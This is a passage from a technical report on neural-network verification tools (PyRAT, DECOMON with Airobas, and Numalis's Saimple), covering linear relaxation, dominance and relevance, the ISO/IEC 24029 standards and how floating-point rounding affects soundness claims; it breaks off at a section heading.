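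An engineer who needs to trust a "true" verdict can give the same specification to PyRAT and to a verifier with a different design and see whether they agree. This would make a bug in one verifier less likely to go unnoticed, but agreement would not rule out a mistake in the specification or in CAISAR's translation of it.

The source code of the CAISAR platform is public, and its manual covers installation, the common commands and two tutorials on standard benchmarks. PyRAT is closed source. CEA grants a free academic licence for research and teaching, and other users need an agreement with CEA. Licence holders receive a Python package that they can run from the command line or inside their own programs. PyRAT's public documentation is mainly the technical paper, which explains the mathematics and algorithms in enough detail for a specialist to check the reasoning, but without the source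 code, outsiders can't check whether the program follows the paper.

PyRAT can save the tree of divisions from a branch-and-bound run, which shows how it split the problem, and a trace of the time and the number of noise symbols at each layer. Users who call it from Python can also inspect the computed sets layer by layer. The developers provide these records to help people find where an analysis loses time or precision. A reviewer could use them to reconstruct how PyRAT reached a verdict, but they are not a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the whole competition is to require verifiers to supply such a proof with every "true" verdict.

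## DECOMON, Airbus's verifier

DECOMON is a Python library for networks built with Keras, a widely used open-source toolkit. It takes a network and an input region and returns a lower and an upper bound on each output. The user compares these bounds with the limits in the property, whereas PyRAT takes the property as an input and returns a verdict. The property is proved if DECOMON's bounds fall within the limits, and usually remains undecided if they don't.

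### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Linear relaxation encloses each output y of a network between two affine functions of the input x:

L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x) for every x in the region.

As with zonotopes, only the non-linear operations need approximation. An unstable ReLU, whose input z ranges from l below zero to u above it, lies between two lines:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any a from 0 to 1.

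The upper line is the same as in PyRAT's zonotopes. The lower line again passes through the origin, but its slope can differ from the upper line's.

In the network that computes the absolute value of x, both ReLUs receive numbers between −1 and 1, so the upper lines are

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

Adding the upper lines gives y ≤ 1, because the terms in x cancel. With a = 0, the lower lines give h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0. These bounds give the true range [0, 1], whereas boxes gave [0, 2].

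The choice of a affects how tight the lower bound is. With a = 1 for h₁ and a = 0 for h₂, the bound is y ≥ x, which is valid but useless because x can be as low as −1. A common rule is to set a to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. DECOMON can also tune the slopes by gradient methods, keeping them between 0 and 1. Every value in that range gives a valid bound, so poor tuning makes the result less precise but still sound.

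Even the best slopes sometimes leave a gap. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

with x in [−1, 1]. Its output climbs from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. The first ReLU is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and the second is at least a(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ (0.5 − 2a)x + 0.5 + a.

The best choice is a = 0.25, which gives y ≤ 0.75. The property "y is at most 0.6" is true, but no choice of slope proves it, so linear relaxation on its own is incomplete. In this case, splitting the region at zero is enough to prove the property. For x below zero, both ReLUs output zero. For x above zero, the first ReLU is exactly x, so a = 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5.

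### Forward and backward propagation

DECOMON can combine the lines across a network's layers in two directions. Forward propagation starts at the input and computes an upper and a lower bound for each node in turn, both as affine functions of the network's inputs. To bound a weighted sum from above, it uses the upper bound of every term with a positive weight and the lower bound of every term with a negative weight, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

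Backward propagation starts by writing the output as a function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and repeats the process layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The best-known such method is CROWN, published in 2018, after which the competition winner α,β-CROWN is named. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a set of tutorial slides by the library's main author, equates CROWN with DeepPoly, a method from abstract interpretation.

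Forward and backward propagation can give different bounds. Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], copies h into two nodes p and q, and outputs y = p − q, which is always zero. Forward propagation bounds p and q separately, each between 0 and 0.5x + 0.5, then combines the upper bound of p with the lower bound of q. This gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so the upper bound on y is 1, and by the same reasoning the lower bound is −1. Backward propagation first rewrites y as h − h, so the coefficients cancel before h needs a linear approximation, and both bounds are exactly zero.

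Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, accordingly rates backward propagation as more accurate. According to the same slides, forward propagation takes about as much computation as running the network, and backward propagation takes at best about as much as computing a gradient. The sizes of the network's input and output also matter. A forward affine bound has one coefficient for every network input, so for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, each node needs about 150,000 coefficients for each of its two bounds. A backward pass instead keeps a set of coefficients for each output, which works well for a network with ten outputs but badly for one that generates images.

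Backward propagation also needs an input interval for every non-linear layer before it can begin. The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, the limits of its input, and those limits depend on the earlier layers, which a backward pass reaches last. Ducoffe calls the source of these intervals an "oracle". The oracle can be a forward pass, or it can be a series of backward passes, each treating the layers before one non-linear layer as a separate network. The second option usually gives tighter intervals but is slower, because a network with ten ReLU layers needs ten such passes before the final one, each longer than the last.

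DECOMON offers seven combinations, which Airbus' *decomon.models package* lists. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the box analysis under another name.

| Method | How it bounds the output | Where the intervals come from |
|---|---|---|
| forward-ibp | forward, with constants | computed along the way |
| forward-affine | forward, with affine functions | computed along the way |
| forward-hybrid | forward, with both | computed along the way |
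| crown-forward-ibp | backward | forward pass with constants |
| crown-forward-affine | backward | forward pass with affine functions |
| crown-forward-hybrid | backward | forward pass with both |
| crown (the default) | backward | backward passes on the earlier layers |

The hybrid methods are useful because, as with PyRAT's boxes and zonotopes, neither kind of bound is always tighter.

A wrong interval can invalidate everything computed after it. Suppose the oracle gives a ReLU the interval [−1, 0.5] when its input can reach 1. The upper line for that interval has slope 1/3, so at z = 1 its value is about 0.67, while the ReLU outputs 1. The line is no longer an upper bound on the ReLU, and the final bound may exclude outputs that the network can produce. A reviewer must therefore be able to trust the oracle as well as the final pass.

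### A Keras model that computes bounds

DECOMON's main design choice is to express this whole computation as another Keras model. Its *clone* function takes a Keras model and returns a DecomonModel, which is also a Keras model. DECOMON first splits any layer with a built-in activation into an affine layer and an activation layer. It then gives each layer a counterpart that computes bounds. For example, Keras's Dense layer, in which every node depends on every node of the previous layer, becomes DecomonDense. According to Airbus' *decomon.layers package*, each forward counterpart is a subclass of the Keras layer it replaces and takes over that layer's weights.

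Using the library takes little code. The example in Airbus' *Getting started* defines a network with two inputs and ten outputs, clones it, and computes bounds for all inputs between 0 and 1. The analysis takes three function calls. The user doesn't have to export the network to a file or derive formulas by hand.

The larger gain is that the bounds are differentiable. A DecomonModel outputs bounds, so Keras can compute how they change with each of the network's weights. A training algorithm can then adjust the weights to tighten the bounds, which is the idea behind certified training. At each step, the training program runs an example through the original network and measures the prediction error. It also runs a box around the example through the DECOMON version, which returns a lower and an upper bound. Two extra terms in the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) penalise a lower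 bound below the permitted minimum and an upper bound above the permitted maximum. Ducoffe's tutorial recommends IBP or CROWN with IBP intervals for certified training, presumably because training has to repeat the analysis thousands of times. Airbus has tried certified training on networks that predict stresses in aircraft parts.

DECOMON includes ready-made losses of this kind. For classifiers, the loss in Airbus' *Source code for decomon.metrics.loss* bounds the score of each wrong class minus the score of the right one. When the bounds are affine functions, it subtracts one from the other before taking the maximum over the region, so that terms in the same input can cancel. PyRAT's extra final layer has a similar effect.

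The same module can estimate how much of a box a proof covers. Suppose the wrong class's score minus the right class's is at most w·x + b over a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ. If one shrinks the box around its centre to a fraction t of its width, the bound stays at or below zero as long as t is no larger than

t = −(w·c + b) / Σᵢ |wᵢ|rᵢ.

If t is 1 or more for every wrong class, the network gives the right class the top score throughout the box. If the smallest t is 0.6, the proof covers a box 60% as wide. A value above 1 doesn't extend the proof beyond the original box, because the affine bounds hold only inside it. This function works only with boxes and affine bounds.

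This design makes every proof depend on Keras and the numerical library beneath it. Keras 3 lets the user choose TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX as the backend. If the backend computed a matrix product incorrectly, or a new version of Keras changed how a layer behaves, DECOMON's bounds could be wrong even if its own code were right. The network under analysis runs on the same software, so comparing its outputs with the bounds might not expose the error. Repeating the analysis on a second backend would help find a fault in the first, but not one in Keras or DECOMON. DECOMON also uses the backend's ordinary rounding, so its soundness argument covers only real-number arithmetic.

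### Supported layers and input regions

DECOMON can analyse a network only if it has a bounding rule for every layer. It has rules for dense and two-dimensional convolutional layers, batch normalisation, two-dimensional max-pooling, and layers that merely rearrange data. It also covers layers that combine two or more branches of a network, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum. Supported activation functions include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, softplus and ELU. The list does not include recurrent layers, which process sequences, or the attention layers of modern language models. If a network contains an unsupported layer, the conversion stops with an error, which is much better for certification than guessing.

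The network must take a single flat list of numbers as input, so an image classifier has to start with a layer that turns the list back into an image.

Affine bounds make it easy to support input regions of different shapes, since the shape only affects how one finds the maximum or minimum of an affine function. For w·x + b, the maximum over each type of region is as follows:

| Input region | Maximum of w·x + b |
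|---|---|
| Box | each positive wᵢ times the input's upper limit, each negative wᵢ times its lower limit, all added to b |
| L∞ ball: no input changes by more than ε | value at the centre, plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights |
| L2 ball: the straight-line distance is at most ε | value at the centre, plus ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights |
| L1 ball: the changes add up to at most ε | value at the centre, plus ε times the largest absolute weight |
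| Convex set with known corners | largest value at any corner |

With weights of 3 and 4 and ε = 1, the three balls add 7, 5 and 4 to the value at the centre. The choice of region can therefore affect whether a proof succeeds, and an engineer should base it on how the real disturbance behaves. For example, independent errors in several sensors fit a box, while a limit on the total error fits an L1 ball.

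Airbus advertises support for all five types of region, but in its *Source code for decomon.models.utils*, the function that prepares a model's inputs handles only boxes and balls and stops with a "not implemented" error for anything else. Describing a region by its corners would in any case be practical only for networks with few inputs, since a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners.

Ducoffe's tutorial lists further regions, including some with a probability distribution over the inputs, such as uniform or Gaussian. According to the slides, the probabilistic approach can enlarge the certified region by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.5 with at least 99.99% confidence. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every input, because rare inputs could still violate the property.

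### Airobas and the other tools around DECOMON

The tutorial presents DECOMON as one of several related libraries. *KerasCustom*, the documentation of a library that adds operations missing from Keras, describes most of them:

- Onnx2Keras3 converts networks from the ONNX format into Keras 3 models. It lets DECOMON analyse networks built with other toolkits, but the proof then also depends on the conversion.
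- JacobiNet computes a network's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output reacts to each input, as a Keras layer. For an affine layer the Jacobian is simply the matrix of weights, which is what a backward pass needs.
- Keras2Marabou is for expressing verification properties. Its name refers to Marabou, a solver-based verifier that can give exact answers on small networks.
- Airobas runs complete verification pipelines.

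Another tool, XAIrobas, appears in the tutorial and in slides by Boumazouza (2025). It guides the formal search with statistical methods for explaining a network's decisions, for instance by trying different orders of the input features.

Airobas makes up for DECOMON's incompleteness. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, describe how it takes a set of test points and checks the region around each one. In their configuration, it applies three methods in turn:

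1. Adversarial attacks search for a counterexample. The attack library is CleverHans, and the usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that worsens the output and keeps it within the region. A successful attack settles the point as "false".
2. DECOMON's version of CROWN computes bounds for the remaining points. If the bounds lie within the limits, the verdict is "true".
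3. An exact solver handles the points that are still undecided. It returns "true" or "false" unless it runs out of time.

Attacks run first because linear relaxation cannot disprove most false properties, and an exact solver takes much longer than an attack to find a counterexample. DECOMON then proves the easy properties, leaving the rest to the solver. On a small Airbus network with 1,000 test points, only four points reached the solver, and the whole run took 16.6 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the solver alone.

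The solver treats the search for a counterexample as a mixed-integer linear programme. In the standard encoding, a ReLU with input h and output z gets an extra variable δ, which can be only 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force z to equal h when δ is 1 and zero when δ is 0, so the programme describes the ReLU exactly, unlike a linear relaxation. Further 0-or-1 variables record whether an output is too high or too low, and a final constraint requires at least one violation. Any solution is therefore a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property is true. Ducoffe and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi, which can also accept the maximum in a ReLU directly, without the constraints on z.

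The limits l and u appear in this encoding too, and tighter limits leave the solver less to search. Airobas's exact stage computes its own limits by symbolic interval propagation and doesn't call Gurobi if these already settle the property. Ducoffe and colleagues planned to give this stage CROWN's tighter limits instead.

A "true" from the second stage can be trusted only as far as DECOMON, Keras and the backend can, and one from the third depends on Gurobi and the encoding. Ducoffe and colleagues describe both formal stages as sound, but that claim covers the methods, not the software that implements them. Lemesle and colleagues object that solvers are often unsound for real arithmetic, and this applies to Gurobi too. Anyone who submits the results as evidence should record which stage settled each point.

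Airobas is open source, and users can reorder or replace its methods or add their own. Its notebooks include a network that estimates braking distance on a runway. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline proves stability only around a finite number of points, not across a continuous operating domain.

### Releases, tests and documentation

Anyone can inspect DECOMON's development, unlike PyRAT's. Ecosyste.ms lists four packaged releases. The notes for version 0.1.0 list almost a hundred changes, many of them housekeeping. The developers adopted the MIT licence, extended the tests from Linux to Windows and macOS, began measuring how much of the code the tests run, and added automatic type checking, which catches errors such as passing text where a function expects a number. Version 0.2.0 moved the library from Keras 2 to Keras 3, and version 0.2.1 fixed a fault in how dense layers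 share their weights.

Some entries bear directly on soundness. Before version 0.1.0, the developers corrected the backward rule for batch normalisation and the softplus activation bounds used when users tune the slopes. The notes are too brief to tell whether either fault produced an invalid bound. According to another entry, the developers relaxed the numerical precision that the tests require. Small tolerances are normal in numerical software, but they can let a test miss a bound that is slightly wrong.

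Airbus's *Contributing* asks developers to add tests for new code and, for each bug fix, a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Separate test environments cover different backends, and the tutorial notebooks can also run as tests. At least one core developer must review a change before it enters the main version.

The team is small, though. Ecosyste.ms lists only two people who have submitted changes, one of whom submitted 36 of the 37 it counted. It also recorded 12 downloads of the package in a month, not including installations directly from GitHub. If DECOMON has few users, its bugs are less likely to be found.

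The documentation consists of installation instructions, tutorials and a reference that the developers generate from comments in the code. The numbered notebooks in Airbus' *Tutorials* cover a sine function, sensor noise, handwritten digits and braking distance. Another notebook, on displaying a DECOMON model's structure, has not worked since the move to Keras 3. The reference is thin in places. It lists the *slope* setting for almost every function but never explains the options. This setting selects the lines that bound an activation function, so an engineer who wants to know exactly which bound DECOMON computes has to read the code.

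It is also unclear which version a new user should choose. The latest package, 0.2.1, is more than two years old, according to Ecosyste.ms. Airbus still describes DECOMON as a tool for TensorFlow, even though Keras 3 also runs on PyTorch and JAX. In an April 2025 tutorial, Ducoffe instructs users to install the "refactor" development branch from GitHub instead of the package, along with JacobiNet and KerasCustom. Ducoffe also keeps a separate copy of Airbus's repository, labelled "ongoing development for decomon", which has no releases.

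A development branch can change at any time, so two engineers who follow the same tutorial a month apart may get different code. A team that relies on DECOMON could record the exact revision it installed, along with those of JacobiNet, KerasCustom, Keras and the backend. It would still have to work out what had changed in DECOMON since version 0.2.1, because the published release notes stop there.

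## Saimple, Numalis's commercial verifier

Saimple is a commercial product, and most public information about it comes from Numalis's own product pages, brochures and slides, whereas outsiders can read DECOMON's code and check PyRAT's mathematics. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, also describes Saimple, but Numalis was one of the three contractors that wrote the report, so it is not an independent source.

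### From a perturbation to a guarantee

Saimple applies abstract interpretation to trained models. According to the EASA report, these include neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Numalis's company slides also list object detectors, random forests and decision trees. Saimple can analyse recurrent networks, for which DECOMON has no rules. Inputs can be images, time series or tables, and support for language is in development. Saimple reads networks in the ONNX format, according to the brochure Numalis' *Saimple*.

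An analysis starts from a perturbation, a disturbance that the system is likely to encounter in use. Numalis' *Image processing* gives the example of an outdoor surveillance camera. The engineer models blur with a standard image library and sets a maximum intensity, and Saimple checks each image for every level of blur up to that maximum. Water droplets on the protective glass have no simple formula, so the engineer describes them with a mask laid over the image. As with PyRAT's claims about rain, a proof applies to real droplets only to the extent that the mask resembles them.

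Saimple encloses all the perturbed versions of an image in one abstract shape and carries it through the network's layers. In Numalis's example, a picture of a runway, the result is "guaranteed to classify as runway" if the output shape lies entirely in the area where "runway" has the top score. Otherwise it is "not guaranteed", which covers both PyRAT's "false" and its "unknown". An over-approximation alone can't always determine whether the classifier is correct up to the chosen perturbation intensity, although Numalis writes that Saimple will prove "whether or not" it is.

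Converting a perturbation to a shape can also go wrong. For example, a pixel's brightness might rise from 100 to 140 as blur increases, then fall to 120 at maximum blur. An interval built from only the lowest and highest blur levels, [100, 120], would leave out some of the images in between, making a proof based on it invalid. The interval [100, 140] covers the pixel's full range, but if every pixel has its own interval, the shape also contains images that no amount of blur could produce, which makes the property harder to prove. Numalis's product pages don't explain how Saimple handles this step.

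Saimple shows the results for a whole validation set on a "robustness map", which colours stable data points blue and unstable ones yellow. Clicking on a point shows more details, including a value called "Delta max", presumably the largest perturbation for which Saimple could prove stability. In the one example on the slides it is 0.00225, but Numalis does not give the unit. If it refers to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, it is just over half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the proof would cover no 8-bit image except the original.

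### Dominance

Numalis calls the guarantee on a classifier "dominance". According to Numalis's *Training improvement*, a class is dominant if its score is always higher than the scores of all other classes. One way to establish this is to compare the intervals of possible scores and check that the lowest score the class can reach over the region is above the highest score of any other class.

For example, a network scores three classes for an image of a runway under blur of intensity t, and each score is an affine function of t.

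| Class | Score | Interval for t from 0 to 0.5 | Interval for t from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 8 − 4t | [6, 8] | [4, 8] |
| Taxiway | 2 + 3t | [2, 3.5] | [2, 5] |
| Road | 1 − t | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |

With blur up to 0.5, the score for "runway" never falls below 6 and no other score rises above 3.5, so "runway" is dominant. With blur up to 1, the intervals for "runway" and "taxiway" overlap between 4 and 5, so comparing them no longer proves that "runway" is dominant. The overlap here reflects a real error, since at t = 1 "taxiway" scores 5 and "runway" only 4.

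An overlap can also be a false alarm. If the score for "taxiway" were 5 − 3t, its interval for t from 0 to 1 would still be [2, 5], but "runway" would lead by 3 − t, which is at least 2. PyRAT's extra layer would settle this case, but Numalis does not say whether Saimple has anything similar.

Dominance is the output that counts as a proof, if Saimple is sound, because it covers every input in the region. Like local robustness, it doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct. In one of Numalis's experiments, "bee" was strongly dominant for a photograph of a wasp.

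Numalis also uses "dominance score" for a class's score on a single picture, such as a value above 0.9 for a rocket. A high score on one picture is an ordinary test result, so a reviewer who reads that a class was dominant should ask for the region and the intervals.

### Relevance

Relevance is the positive or negative influence of each input on the network's result. For an image, Saimple displays relevance as a map in which red pixels raise the score of the chosen class and blue pixels lower it. The user can lay the map over the picture or show only the most influential pixels.

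The wasp comes from an experiment in which Numalis deliberately trained a network on biased data: 2,469 pictures of bees in natural surroundings and 2,816 of wasps in laboratory-like ones. The network correctly classified a bee on a natural background and a wasp on a laboratory background, but got both wrong when the backgrounds were swapped. The relevance maps covered the insects but also flowers and other parts of the background. Numalis then trained a second network on 3,183 pictures of each insect in both kinds of surroundings. This network classified all four test pictures correctly, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Its relevance maps concentrated more on the insects' bodies. After 1 and 15 rounds of training, the flower still had an influence and no class was dominant.

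Numalis concludes that Saimple detected the bias, helped correct it and ensured that the new network was free of it. The experiment reports maps for only four pictures, which is too few to support the last claim. Swapping the backgrounds had already exposed the bias without formal analysis.

A second example better shows how relevance can be used. A network correctly recognised an airliner in front of mountains and clouds, but the relevance map also highlighted the clouds and the outline of the mountains. Guided by the map, Numalis replaced the upper part of the picture with a uniform colour, which removed the aircraft, and the network still answered "airliner". It gave the same answer when the upper and lower parts were both uniform and only the line between them remained. These results support Numalis's hypothesis that the network had learned to detect the boundary between sky and land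 or cloud.

Relevance is therefore an aid to interpretation. Even if Saimple computes every pixel's influence rigorously, a person has to decide whether those pixels are the right ones. Numalis says that relevance "gives an indication" of how a model works, and that a map that doesn't match the object as people see it isn't always a sign of a fault. The company's newer slides list relevance under explainability, separately from robustness. According to the EASA report, formal methods are suitable for relevance only when combined with empirical assessment.

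### Records for an examiner

Much of Saimple's sales material is about record-keeping. According to Numalis, the tool timestamps each validation so that users can track how a network's robustness and relevance maps change over time. Engineers can run the analysis from scripts each time they retrain a network and compare the new version with the old one. They could then find that an update has made the network less stable even though its accuracy on the test set has stayed the same.

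Saimple also generates audit reports, and users can export the explainability results for a larger study. Numalis mentions traceability to requirements and a record of each correction's effect. These functions suit aviation's demand for traceability. Numalis describes the reports on its product pages but doesn't show one, so it is hard to judge how much of an analysis a reader could reconstruct. A useful report would at least identify the exact network, region, settings and version of Saimple.

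The version matters particularly for customers who use Saimple as an online service, because the operator can update it between two analyses. Numalis offers companies with strict security requirements installation on their own machines, which keeps their networks in-house. Local installation could also make it easier to use the same version throughout a project.

All these records concern the customer's network. Tool qualification would require separate records of how Numalis specified, developed and tested Saimple itself.

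### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Numalis presents Saimple as implementing the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to Numalis, its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, is the editor of all the documents in the series. An editor maintains the text and helps the national delegations reach consensus on it.

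Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page technical report that gives an overview of existing statistical, formal and empirical methods. It provides background and doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for networks.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on the use of formal methods. It describes three steps: define a model of the system that captures all its possible behaviours, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. The standard covers four kinds of property:

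- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- Relevance is the relative importance of each input's effect on the output, compared with all other inputs.
- Reachability describes whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment.

The stability requirements are the closest to what a verifier does. Users must define the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, by clearly stated attributes. A stability criterion must specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability property expected, and it must hold throughout the domain, not just on a set of examples. Users who compare two networks by this criterion must check that both perform the same task, and must use the same domain and objective for both. Saimple's comparison of versions would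 have to meet these conditions.

These rules make a robustness claim precise enough to check, but they let the user choose the size of the region. A proof for a change of half a brightness step and a proof for heavy blur can both satisfy the stability criterion. An aviation project would still have to show that its region matches the operational design domain. Part 2 has no separate clause on qualifying the verifier.

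According to the EASA report, ISO/IEC documents also tend to use "robustness" to cover what EASA separates into stability and robustness. An applicant therefore can't simply copy a heading from an ISO/IEC assessment into an EASA one.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, which ISO/IEC lists as under development with voting closed. The text that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in December 2025 requires developers to set and justify robustness thresholds, and to test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations.

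### Editor and vendor

Numalis's part in the series can be seen favourably, because people who have built a verifier know what such tools can prove, and few companies have built one for industry. The EASA report says that most available tools are academic and only a few industrial solutions are emerging. Ioualalen also doesn't decide the content alone. ISO's members vote on the drafts, and the Numalis brochure says that fifteen countries supported starting work on part 2. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* names Patrick Bezombes as convenor for part 3.

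But Numalis also uses its standards work to sell Saimple. On a trade-fair page, it says that Saimple helps to match the requirements of part 2 "due to the fact that" its chief executive is the editor. In an earlier version of its slides, the company described its mission as both making an analyser for AI and writing international standards on robustness. Numalis expects European standards for the AI Act to refer to the 24029 series, which would widen the market for tools that implement it. Ioualalen is helping to write those European standards too. The company also offers consulting and auditing, and takes part in a project on the framework for notified bodies, the organisations that will assess products under the Act.

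Part 2 gives Saimple no obvious advantage in proving stability, because it accepts solvers, reachability analysis and model checking as well as abstract interpretation. PyRAT and DECOMON could therefore also supply evidence for a stability criterion. Relevance is a less obvious choice than stability for a standard on robustness, and it is one of Saimple's two main outputs. This overlap could be because Numalis steered the standard towards its product or because it built the product around properties that the committee's experts consider useful, but the public documents don't show which.

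The trade-fair argument is weak because editing a standard is good evidence that someone knows what it requires, but not that a particular program computes correct bounds. While the standard was still in preparation, Numalis also announced that Saimple would be the first tool to implement part 2 natively, so the announcement can't be the result of an assessment against the final text.

### What outsiders cannot check

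Numalis has not published Saimple's source code or named the tool's abstract domains on its product pages. The choice of domain can determine whether a verifier proves a true property, as the absolute-value network showed for boxes and zonotopes. The EASA report has a table of successful stability proofs by abstract domain, but the table's title doesn't identify the tool that produced them.

The product pages also don't explain how Saimple rounds its own calculations. Numalis says that the tool can check whether a network remains robust when moved to hardware with lower numerical precision, but this concerns rounding in the network. It is therefore unclear whether Saimple has an equivalent of PyRAT's sound mode, and whether a "guaranteed" result holds for real-number arithmetic, the computer's arithmetic or both.

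Saimple also did not take part in the 2025 VNN-COMP, where other tools' counterexamples might have exposed a false proof. Its main published use in aviation is in MLEAP, but Numalis itself was responsible for the robustness work there, according to its *MLEAP project*. A joint study by Numalis and the data company Octopize used Saimple to compare models of heart signals trained on original and synthetic data, and found them similarly robust. The study evaluated the data rather than Saimple. No independent evaluation of Saimple's accuracy has come to light.

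## Rounding error and the network that actually runs

The mathematics behind zonotopes and linear relaxation uses exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some real numbers and rounds other results to one of these. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant decimal digits.

An imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits makes the effect easy to see. Suppose a node computes

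y = x + 0.004 + 0.004

for x in [0, 1], so that y can be as high as 1.008. A verifier on this computer that adds from left to right first gets 1 + 0.004 = 1.004 for its upper bound and rounds it to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. The computed upper bound excludes the true value 1.008, and the verifier would report the false property "y is at most 1.005" as proved.

The order of operations also affects the result. If the computer adds the two constants first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. The same thing happens in real formats. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in floating-point arithmetic. In the 64-bit format, the results are 0.6000000000000001 and 0.6.

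When a node adds up n products, the total rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format and 0.0005 in the 16-bit format. For a node with 25 inputs, like those in the mooring-line network, n·u is about 0.0000015 in 32 bits. For a node that reads all 3,072 values of a small colour image, it is 0.00018 in 32 bits and 1.5 in 16 bits, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound depends on the size of the terms, so the error can be large compared with the result if the terms mostly cancel.

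### Outward rounding

Ordinary processors let a program choose the direction of rounding. A verifier with outward rounding uses this to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, the upper bound becomes 1.01 after the first addition and 1.02 after the second. The final bound is above the true maximum of 1.008, so it is loose but valid, and the verifier no longer proves that y is at most 1.005.

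Rounding needs more care with zonotopes than with boxes because a generator multiplies a noise symbol that can be positive or negative. Rounding the generator up therefore raises the result for some inputs and lowers it for others. The verifier has to track the rounding error, for example with a small interval around each generator or an extra noise symbol. Lemesle and colleagues refer readers to earlier work for the details of zonotopes that remain sound despite rounding.

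### Three claims of soundness

A claim that a verifier is sound can refer to three different objects:

- **The real-valued function.** The proof holds for the network as a mathematical function, with exact arithmetic.
- **A floating-point execution.** The proof holds for the outputs of a program that runs the network in a stated number format, with stated rules for rounding and the order of operations.
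- **The network on the target processor.** The proof holds for the version that flies, after engineers have compiled it and perhaps converted its constants to shorter numbers.

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding occurs in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. Outward rounding protects against errors in the verifier's calculations but does not by itself account for errors in the network's.

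Suppose a node computes y = (x + 0.004) − x. A zonotope analysis cancels x and gets exactly 0.004, which proves that y is at least 0.003 in real arithmetic. But at x = 1, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.004 to 1.00, subtracts 1 and outputs 0, so the running network violates the property. A box analysis with outward rounding would have covered this output if it had repeated the network's operations in the same format and order, because ordinary rounding always gives a result between the rounded-down and rounded-up values. More precise domains lose this protection when they cancel terms that the network doesn't cancel.

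*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a 32-bit example. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input produces a number halfway between two representable ones. The computer rounds it up, and the larger denominator makes the quotient too small. A correct proof that the mathematical function never decreases therefore doesn't guarantee the same for the program's output.

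A verifier can cover a floating-point execution only if it has the details of that execution or allows for every possibility. According to Manino and colleagues, ONNX files, which PyRAT and Saimple read, don't contain enough detail. The files record a network's operations but not, for instance, the order in which a matrix multiplication adds up its products. Activation functions such as tanh also add uncertainty because they often rely on a mathematical library, and C libraries may compute them differently.

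The target processor introduces further differences. A compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero; according to Murray, TensorFlow does this in 32-bit arithmetic. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations, lists reordered sums, merged operations and changes in scheduling as reasons deployed systems can give different outputs for the same input. Some operator libraries give reproducible results, but they run more slowly and take more engineering work.

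Quantisation, which replaces a network's constants with numbers from a coarser scale, can have a much larger effect than ordinary rounding. Suppose a node adds up 100 inputs between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.126, so its output is at most 12.6. If the target stores weights in steps of 0.01, each weight becomes 0.13 and the output can reach 13. A proof that the original output is at most 12.8 therefore does not carry over to the quantised node. Some aircraft collision-avoidance networks use 8-bit integers, and the effect of quantisation is one reason EASA's W-shaped process includes a second verification after conversion.

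Once a network uses only integers, though, its arithmetic can be easier to describe. Integer addition is exact in any order, provided that the totals fit in the available bits. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) verify networks for integer-only processors by modelling their operations bit by bit. To prove something about a quantised network, an engineer should therefore give the verifier that network and its exact rules for scaling and rounding.

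### PyRAT on the CPU and the GPU

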